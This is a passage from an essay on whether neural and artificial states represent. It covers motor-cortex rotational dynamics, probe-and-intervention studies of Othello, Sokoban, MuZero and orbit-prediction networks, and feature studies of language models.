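Here **r** is the list of all the neurons' firing rates, and **u** is input from elsewhere. In this view, the activity before a reach sets the system's starting point, and the activity during the reach follows from it. A neuron may fire more for rightward reaches even if its function isn't to signal "right". According to the Simons Foundation (2020), the idea dates to at least 1992, but testing it required recordings from large numbers of neurons.

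Churchland and colleagues analysed recordings from four monkeys making up to 108 kinds of reach. For each kind, they averaged every neuron's firing over repeated trials, and they subtracted what was common to all the reaches. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many variables with a few, to reduce the activity to six patterns. Finally, they looked for rotation among these patterns by fitting the equation

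d**x**/dt = M**x**

where **x** is the position of the activity in the six-dimensional space and M is a *skew-symmetric* matrix, which can turn **x** around but cannot make it grow or shrink. Churchland and colleagues call the method jPCA. It picks out the plane in which the rotation is strongest.

In two dimensions, the equation means that d*x*₁/dt = −ω*x*₂ and d*x*₂/dt = ω*x*₁, where ω sets the speed of rotation. At 2.5 turns a second, a quarter turn takes 100 milliseconds. A reach that starts at (1, 0) is at (0, 1) after 100 milliseconds and at (−1, 0) after 200. Another reach that starts at (−1, 0) follows the same circle from the opposite side. A neuron whose firing rises and falls with *x*₁ fires more for the first reach before the movement, but more for the second 200 milliseconds later. A researcher who asked which reach the neuron encodes would get opposite answers at these two times,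 although the rule behind its activity never changed. Real neurons in the motor cortex often reverse their preferences in this way.

Churchland and colleagues found that the activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even when the monkeys' hands moved in opposite directions or followed curves. The best plane accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the data on average, and two or three planes together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent. Simulated neurons tuned to velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity and other features of the movement, did not produce consistent rotations, and neither did the monkeys' muscles. Yet the researchers could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle almost exactly by adding together two simulated rotations of different speeds. The rotations were also about as quick for slow reaches as for fast ones, whereas most theories on which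 neurons encode the movement predict quicker changes for faster movements. Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex works as "an engine of movement".

### Whether the rotations reveal a mechanism

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalysed some of the data and offered a simpler description. Different neurons reached their peak firing at different times, in roughly the same order for every reach, which is enough to produce a rotation. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine wave, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

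To show that jPCA can find rotations in little more than a sequence of activity, Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons with no connection to movement. Each neuron fired a single burst, slightly later than the neuron before it, and the size of the burst varied at random between conditions. jPCA found rotations, provided that the whole sequence started later in some conditions than in others. When all the neurons fired at once, the rotations disappeared. Lebedev and colleagues add that one could combine recordings from different monkeys and still find rotations, even though the monkeys' brains don't form one dynamical system.

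The critics are right that a rotation does not identify the mechanism that produced it. Neurons may fire in sequence because they excite one another, because they share an input, or because they belong to successive stages of processing. But the criticism has a significant qualification, which is that the sequence must start at different times in different conditions. jPCA normally removes whatever is common to all conditions, so a sequence that is the same every time leaves only noise. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the real data so that each neuron's responses no longer belonged to the right reaches, the standard method stopped producing circles. They regard this as a technical flaw. Churchland and colleagues could equally say that the rotations in the original data depended on how activity differed from one reach to another, not just on a fixed order of firing.

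Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had already compared the two kinds of model in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching* (2016). They found that simulated neurons tuned to direction could also produce rotations if they responded with different delays, but concluded that a dynamical system explained the recordings better.

Later recordings limit how far the finding generalises. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found the usual rotations when monkeys reached, but weak rotations or none when they grasped. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found rotations when monkeys corrected their posture after something pushed the arm, and also found them in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Rotations could therefore come from a system that continually responds to the state of the limb,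 as well as from an "engine" that runs by itself after a starting push. But, as Churchland and colleagues point out, feedback from a moving hand cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of activity, because the hand has not yet moved.

### From activity to content

Cisek, whose hypothesis depends on neurons that specify possible actions, is wary of the word "representation". In an email that a reader posted in the forum thread *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, he calls the subject "a bit of a semantic mess" and considers correlation alone too inclusive a standard for representation.

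Correlations from well-designed experiments can still narrow down what a state might represent. A neuron in F5 that fires when a monkey grasps with its hand or its mouth, but not when it scratches, is unlikely to represent a particular finger movement. But correlations alone don't show whether the rest of the brain uses the activity as a sign of anything.

Decoding shows that a simple decoder can extract the information from neural activity, which is more than a correlation with one neuron shows. Lebedev and colleagues also demonstrated the limits of decoding. They trained a linear decoder to turn the motor cortex recordings into a point that traced a figure of eight, and it also worked on reaches outside its training data. Nobody thinks that a reaching monkey's motor cortex represents a figure of eight. The decoder succeeded because the activity changed over time in a regular way, which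 a decoder can use as a clock to draw almost any shape.

Dekleva and colleagues' decoding is more convincing because the decoded plans also predicted things they had not trained the decoder to find, including free choices, reaction times and mistakes. A figure of eight would predict none of these. The match between the decoded plans and what the monkey did suggests that its brain used the same differences in activity as the decoder, though some other area could have caused both the activity and the choice.

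Only an intervention can rule that out. *Effect of viewing distance on object responses* cites an experiment in which researchers temporarily silenced F5 with a drug and monkeys then had trouble shaping their hands to fit an object before touching it. The area's activity therefore contributes to choosing a grip rather than merely accompanying the choice. But silencing a whole area cannot show what any pattern within it stands for. Stimulating the neurons for a whole-hand grip while the monkey reached for a small sphere would be more informative. If the hand opened too wide, that would be good evidence that the pattern specifies a grip. It would still not decide whether the pattern was a description of the sphere as large or only an instruction to open the hand, and a radical enactivist would deny that it was either.

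Both sides of the motor cortex dispute can accept that the brain represents. An equation for how activity changes describes the vehicles but doesn't settle whether they have content. Churchland and colleagues hoped to "transcend the controversy" over what single neurons represent, but on their account the state before a reach determines which movement follows, which makes that state a reasonable candidate for directive content. The dynamical view does challenge the narrower idea that each neuron has a fixed content, such as "rightward". A neuron that fires most for one reach during preparation and for the opposite reach 200 milliseconds later cannot have the same content throughout, so if the motor cortex has representations, their vehicles are probably patterns across many neurons.

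## Probing and altering networks trained on narrow tasks

Neuroscientists can silence an area of a monkey's brain, but they can rarely change one pattern of activity within it without affecting the rest. In an artificial network, researchers can read the activity of every unit, change any of it and run the network again on the same input. The clearest experiments use small networks trained on a single game or puzzle, because researchers know exactly what there is to represent.

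### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's internal states without changing the network. A linear probe computes a separate weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and selects the answer with the highest total. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (1, 2), and the probe classifies a square on a game board as occupied or empty. If the weights are (1, 0) for "occupied" and (0, 1) for "empty", the totals are 1 and 2, so the probe outputs "empty". A nonlinear probe is a small network that can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum misses.

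Researchers can also use the probe's weights to change the network's state. Adding three times the "occupied" weights turns (1, 2) into (4, 2), which the probe classifies as "occupied". The later layers then run on the altered activations. If the network now behaves as it should when the square is occupied, it was probably using the information the probe detected.

A successful probe alone does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a network whose middle layer has two halves. One half contains a model of the world, but the later layers read only the other half. A probe would find the world model even though that model has no effect on the output.

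A probe's score can also depend on how much can be predicted from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from all of it. In one experiment, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because less could be predicted from the new data rather than because the network's representation had got worse. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, but the probe recovered a similar share of the distance between them, 78 per cent before the change and 82 per cent after it.

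Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer criteria for saying that a network has learned a world model, meaning an internal description of the current state of the world. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to extract the description. The description must be *learned*, so that no equally simple function could get it straight from the input. It must be *emergent*, so that one cannot simply read it off the output. It must also be *causal*, meaning that some aspect of the output depends on it, though they do not expect it to determine the whole output except in very simple networks.

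### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, one has to keep track of discs that may have changed colour several times.

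Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It was given no information about the board or the colours of the discs. After training, its highest-rated move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The network had not just memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

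They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different board, such as one with a white disc turned black. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68,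 when the network was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.12.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network cannot have been recalling what usually followed in similar games. They also changed one square at a time to see which squares affected a given prediction. In almost all cases, the important squares were the ones that made the move legal. The board state therefore seems to do more than relay a signal, which is all that many supposed representations do, according to Ramsey.

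### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

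Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a "mine" disc is black on odd turns and white on even ones. A probe therefore needs both ownership and the turn to work out the colour. No weighted sum of the two gives the colour, for the same reason that no linear decoder could detect the mug from the two light-sensitive cells.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's weights for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer, without gradual adjustment, which left an average of only 0.10 errors. Adding the weights for "empty" made the network predict moves as if a disc had never been there, with an average of 0.02 errors. They also found that some components gathered information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same encoding and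 explains it by the rules of the game, since which moves are legal depends on whose discs are where and not on their colour.

The content is agent-relative in one sense. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players and has no side of its own, so "mine" can only mean "belonging to whoever moves next". The labels of discs that nobody touched therefore swap after every turn, and two players looking at the same board would need opposite labels, much as an adult and a child need different states about which mugs they can grasp. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between ownership and colour, so the finding is mainly about format. The network must also get ownership right to predict a legal move, but ownership is not itself a possibility for action, as "a disc can go here" would be. The board state therefore counts as a pragmatic representation only in the broader sense.

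The content looks descriptive in either case. After an intervention, the list of moves implies one board, but the internal state matches another, and the network's predictions fit the internal state, as one would expect if that state were a false description. However, the experimenters caused the error, as when someone stimulates a toad's nerve. The network's own rare mistakes would be more natural evidence if its illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe decodes.

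Othello-GPT meets all four criteria for a world model, but its internal board state does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, its predicted moves are increasingly often correct in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the internal board state still changes the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the board state and a simpler rule.

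Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned the layout of the Othello board. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that in networks trained on several variants of the game, a probe trained on one variant could alter the internal board state in another almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other variant.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

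Othello-GPT's board state describes the present. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for states that concern the future. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers had not given it a component for predicting the results of its actions. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

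For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could work out the correct answers only after the agent had finished the level.

The network has 32 units in each layer for every square of the grid. Linear probes that read only those 32 units did far better than probes that read the picture of the puzzle. The decoded directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes saw a longer path replace one that was blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

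To test whether the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the units for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

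| Layer changed | Agent walked the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushed the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns varied greatly in their effects, so some of the successes may come from merely disturbing the units along the short route. But that would not explain why the probe's patterns consistently did much better than the random ones.

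These states are better candidates for directive than for descriptive content. Although "a box will leave this square to the left" could be read as a prediction, the agent usually made it true when Bush and colleagues inserted it, as the simulated bacterium did with its expectation of facing up the gradient. The states also concern squares that the agent will not reach for many moves, so they are not just the beginning of its next movement, though it can still see the whole puzzle. Because the states are plans, they do not fit the criteria for a world model well. They are learned, emergent and causal, but they do not describe the current state of the puzzle, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work.

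A planner also needs some information about what its actions do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how another Sokoban network plans. Certain units store future moves, and the connections between them encode how each action changes a position. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a planned path and erase its last steps, which lets an alternative develop. The connections plausibly have descriptive content about the agent's own actions, because they would be wrong if the rules changed so that a push moved a box two squares.

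### Models that only have to get the values right

An agent can plan well with a model that is wrong about what will happen. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from it, with later rewards usually counting for less. A planner estimates this value by adding the immediate reward to

γ × (average value of the next state)

where γ is the discount for waiting one step. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and every assignment of values under consideration.

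Suppose pressing a button opens door A or door B with equal probability. The room behind A is worth 10, the room behind B is worth nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With no immediate reward, pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. A model in which the button always opens door C, to a room worth 5, also gives 4.5. This model is wrong about how often each door opens, but it works equally well for planning because it gives the same value. If the agent's goals change so that C is worth nothing, the true model still gives 4.5, while the false one gives 0.

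Grimm and colleagues prove that adding more policies and values narrows the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left. For an environment with 20 states, five actions and known rewards, five suitable policies and 20 suitable assignments of values are enough. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which the wide range of goals revealed the environment.

MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, has a model of this kind. It turns what it observes into a hidden state, predicts how each possible action would change that state, and searches through the predicted futures. It is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not what it will observe. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the agent can therefore "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate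 planning".

The model that MuZero learns is accurate only within limits. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with the real ones. The predictions were very good over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were worst for actions the agent was unlikely to choose. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which another part of the network assigns a high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, searching with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. The guidance seems to keep the search among actions whose results the model can predict, so MuZero's model is action-oriented, much like those of the simulated bacteria.

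In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to reconstruct the game from MuZero's hidden states. It reconstructed Go boards well, and they became blurred only after the model had predicted many moves ahead. Atari screens were harder, and in Breakout the ball was often missing. But the network and the decoder were trained together, which encouraged the network to keep the information the decoder needed. The decodable boards therefore did not emerge from learning to play alone, and ordinary MuZero may preserve less. The missing ball is also not good evidence that the hidden states lacked information about it. The agent still played Breakout well, which would be hard without any such information, and a decoder trained to reproduce a whole screen is penalized little for omitting a few pixels.

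MuZero's designers built its search around its model, so no intervention is needed to show that it uses the model. The predicted rewards and values also have clear accuracy conditions, and He and colleagues measured the error in some of these predictions. This supports the view that the predictions have descriptive content, but that content is about the rewards the agent can expect. The recommended moves have directive content. It is much less certain that any hidden state also represents a stone or a ball, since training does not require it.

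### Predicting orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has learned why its predictions are right. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

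Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using such forces to predict positions, it should have needed little further training to output them. Vafa and colleagues gave it some correct forces as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five sets of solar systems. The five formulas were all different and nonsensical, and three did not include distance. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

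The network could have succeeded in other ways. Johannes Kepler used the elliptical shape of the planets' orbits to predict their positions, decades before Newton explained why the orbits have that shape. A network can likewise continue a curve without computing what produces it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues probed its codes for the bins and found only a rough map of space, too inaccurate for calculating distances. They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses to it, while those given only the last few positions developed representations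 of force, because over short intervals the next position depends only on the previous two.

The original network's success at prediction is therefore not evidence that it has descriptive or directive content about forces. Liu and colleagues' networks are better candidates for having descriptive content, but what that content is about depends on how much of the past the networks are given as input.

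Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They trained the networks further on small sets of games with arbitrary labels, giving the same label to games that had led to the same board. The networks did not generalise very well from one game to others that led to the same board, and they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When trained to report the board itself, the networks often gave one that was wrong in places but still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

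This may be compatible with the 99.6 per cent accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes, because that figure is for single squares. If errors on different squares were independent, about 23 per cent of complete boards would still contain at least one. Further training also changes a network, so it tests what the network learns easily rather than what its states already contain. Still, if these networks tend to group boards that allow the same moves, they organise the game partly by what a player can do next, which is closer to an affordance than the labels "mine" and "yours" are.

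## What the internal states of language models stand for

Researchers who probe an Othello network know to look for a board. With a large language model, they don't know in advance what to look for, because the training text covers almost everything people write about. They therefore often start by finding recurring patterns in the model's internal states, called features, and then decide what each one stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it.

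### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or its training might have linked the words "Dallas" and "Austin" directly.

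Single units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, "replacement" model to imitate the first using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They traced which features affected which others on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features promote "Austin". The model also seemed to use a shortcut that skipped the middle step.

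Because the replacement model is only an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the swap experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

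The "say a capital" features are good candidates for directive content. They help produce the name of a capital, but which capital the model names depends on which U.S. state's features are active. The same "say a capital" features can therefore lead to different words, which is the flexibility Ward requires of an internal state that represents an outcome.

The Texas features look more descriptive. After the swap, the model answered as if Dallas were in California, as it would if it contained a false description of where Dallas is. But the Texas features might instead work as an instruction to produce words connected with Texas. The swap fits this reading too, because a system with one instruction to say something Californian and another to say a capital would be expected to answer "Sacramento". A better test would use a question whose answer is a word unconnected with either state, such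 as whether the state containing Dallas borders the Pacific. If activating the California features changed "no" to "yes", they would be doing more than promoting Californian words. The features might also both describe and instruct, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

Descriptive and directive states can also vary independently in more serious cases. Other researchers have changed whether a model treats a request as harmful separately from whether it refuses the request.

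Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels for features "very rough interpretations", and the labels could mislead. A list of the texts in which a feature is active doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the feature. Someone who saw only that a feature was active in sentences about capital cities might label it "capital cities", which sounds like a description, and miss that the feature promotes a certain kind of answer. The list also can't show whether a feature stands for the state of Texas or the word "Texas", much as a list of what makes a toad snap can't show whether the toad's internal state stands for food or worm-like motion.

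Lindsey and colleagues reduced one risk by choosing their labels before they measured the effects of the interventions. But the features come from the replacement model, and a different replacement model might divide the same activity differently. On Egan's deflationary view, the labels are a gloss on real vehicles, yet here it is uncertain what the vehicles are. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

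Some features concern words the model has not yet written. When the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. Like the planned moves in Sokoban, these states are more plausibly directive than descriptive. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

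### A map of a grid

Researchers can more easily check what a language model represents when its task has a known layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model received a text drawing of a walled grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, that showed its position and a goal. It wrote out some reasoning and then chose a move.

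Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square was open, a wall, the goal or the agent's position. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent on grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe was right only 39.1 per cent of the time on those grids.

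In the decoded maps, the nonlinear probe correctly labelled the goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled nearby squares as the goal too, and it missed many walls. When Arghal and colleagues took the single most likely square for the goal or the agent, it was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

They suggest that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe's failure is weak evidence for this. The probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the coordinates, so for any one grid it can assign each type of square only to a single unbroken region. It could not have reproduced scattered walls however the model stored them.

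Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's moves fitted the decoded maps by calculating the best moves on each map and comparing them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 per cent were optimal on the true grid, so the moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the map that was supposed to explain them. The mistakes are more informative, because 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, as one would expect if the model had chosen its moves sensibly from an inaccurate map.

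Some of these matches must be coincidences, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good. In the most maze-like grids, where there is usually only one good move, the figure was 37 per cent. Arghal and colleagues found a better fit when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

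A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from the states just before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from those just after. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the decoder got the first five moves exactly right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve this only 0.1 per cent of the time, but a decoder that repeated one likely direction would also beat random guessing, because routes often run straight. The map also became harder to decode, with the map probe's accuracy falling from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards.

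None of this shows that the model uses the map. When Arghal and colleagues altered one layer at a time at the positions where they had decoded the map, the model's choices stayed the same. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, changing the decoded board changed the predicted moves. The map in GPT-OSS-20B is therefore a representation at Baker and colleagues' Level 2, but there is no good evidence yet that it reaches Level 3.

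One possible explanation is that the model doesn't need an inner map, because the drawing of the grid stays in the prompt and the model can use it again whenever it computes a move. If it does, it is using the text much as Brooks's robots used the room, which they kept sensing instead of storing a model of it. The decoded map might then be a by-product of reading the prompt.

Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues concerns something like an affordance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the training text had linked keys with progress in games. The model could reach the goal without the key and nearly always did, so this looks more like a directive that didn't suit the task than a false description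 of the grid.

### Text or the world

Even if the model did use its map, the map might represent the arrangement of characters in the prompt. The same doubt applies to the Texas features, because a model trained only on text has never encountered Texas, only the word "Texas" and the words around it.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem by imagining a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word with the thing. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether language models could avoid this problem through structural representation, in which relations among a model's states mirror relations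 in the world.

Language models' internal states mirror many features of the world. Williams describes experiments in which linear probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from language models. Other experiments found that models' states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But the way people use colour words also mirrors the relations among colours, so a model that tracked only the words would mirror the colours as a side effect. *Language writ large* similarly suggests that some of the apparent depth of chatbots' answers comes from constraints inherent in human language at large scale.

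Representation requires more than mirroring, and Williams takes two further conditions from Shea. Later processing must use the relations among the states, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

There is some evidence for the first condition. Williams reports that researchers extracted the change a model makes to its internal state between "Poland" and "Warsaw". When they added the same change to the state for "China", the model produced "Beijing". The model therefore seemed to rely on a consistent relation between its states for countries and capitals, although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The swap from Texas to California is less relevant because it shows what individual features do, not whether the relations between them matter.

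The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the result is true. For many models, people then rate the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. This second stage favours true answers partly because they are true, so Williams thinks it can give a model tasks that concern the world.

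This is a reasonable way to separate the tasks, but the second stage may achieve less than Williams hopes. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and most of them would also have approved of "Warsaw". Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, depends less on anyone's beliefs.

A model trained only to predict words might still represent the world to do so. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a model's states to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. The real relation and the word statistics differ in cases like Australia, which texts may mention more often with Sydney than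 with Canberra.

Researchers have carried out part of this test. They pushed two models' internal states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models got worse at identifying each city's country. Williams points out that they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the statistics of the words. That comparison will be hard, because a good language model tracks more than how often two words occur together. It also tracks that "the capital of Australia is" is usually followed by "Canberra". For most well-known facts, the relevant statistics match the truth almost perfectly. The most useful cases would be widespread mistakes, where most texts are wrong but the model has enough other evidence to work out the truth.

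### Predicting without acting

Enactivists object instead that a language model learns from a record of other people's dealings with the world and has none of its own. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, accept that brains and generative AI both use models that generate predictions. But an organism's model has to capture and control how its actions affect what it senses, whereas generative AI systems learn passively. They argue that acting on the world lets an organism keep testing its best models, and that this is essential to developing genuine understanding. They do not object to representations as such, and one of them, Andy Clark, has defended action-oriented representations for decades.

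Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, go further and object to treating language models as agents at all, since they see them as only models. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* takes up their example of a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light. The system may predict the next colour perfectly without understanding how anyone could change the sequence. When the light breaks down, it has "nothing to fall back on", while an enactive system could intervene, explore and correct itself.

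The paper's second objection is that a language model has no standards of success of its own. An organism has them because it has to stay alive, but a language model learns to imitate what people have written and, on this view, can't evaluate its own output without an external signal. *The Problem of Meaning* similarly holds that the information in a computer has meaning only for the computer's users. The second objection is independent of the first, since a machine could act on the world and learn from the results without having anything at stake.

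If the first objection is right and learning by acting produces a very different kind of internal state, the states of models that learn from text should differ visibly from those of systems that learn to act. Milano and Nolfi (2026) tested for such a difference in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. They trained a network to control an agent in a simple simulated room, following instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The network started with no knowledge of language, so only the demands of control shaped its states for the instructions. They then compared the arrangement of these states with the arrangement in models trained on text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with several large language models scored between 0.70 and 0.73, close to the match among the language models themselves.

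This suggests that text preserves much of the structure that matters for simple actions, but the design of the comparison weakens the evidence. The 108 instructions combined six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so two systems might arrange the instructions similarly just because both detect which words the instructions share. The agent also learned by imitating recorded demonstrations from a program that could already do the tasks. It never had to try something, fail and adjust, which is the part of acting that Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential.

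### Language models with robot bodies

Language models can now act by running programs, using websites and controlling robots, so one can check whether they are as helpless as the traffic-light example implies. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

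The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

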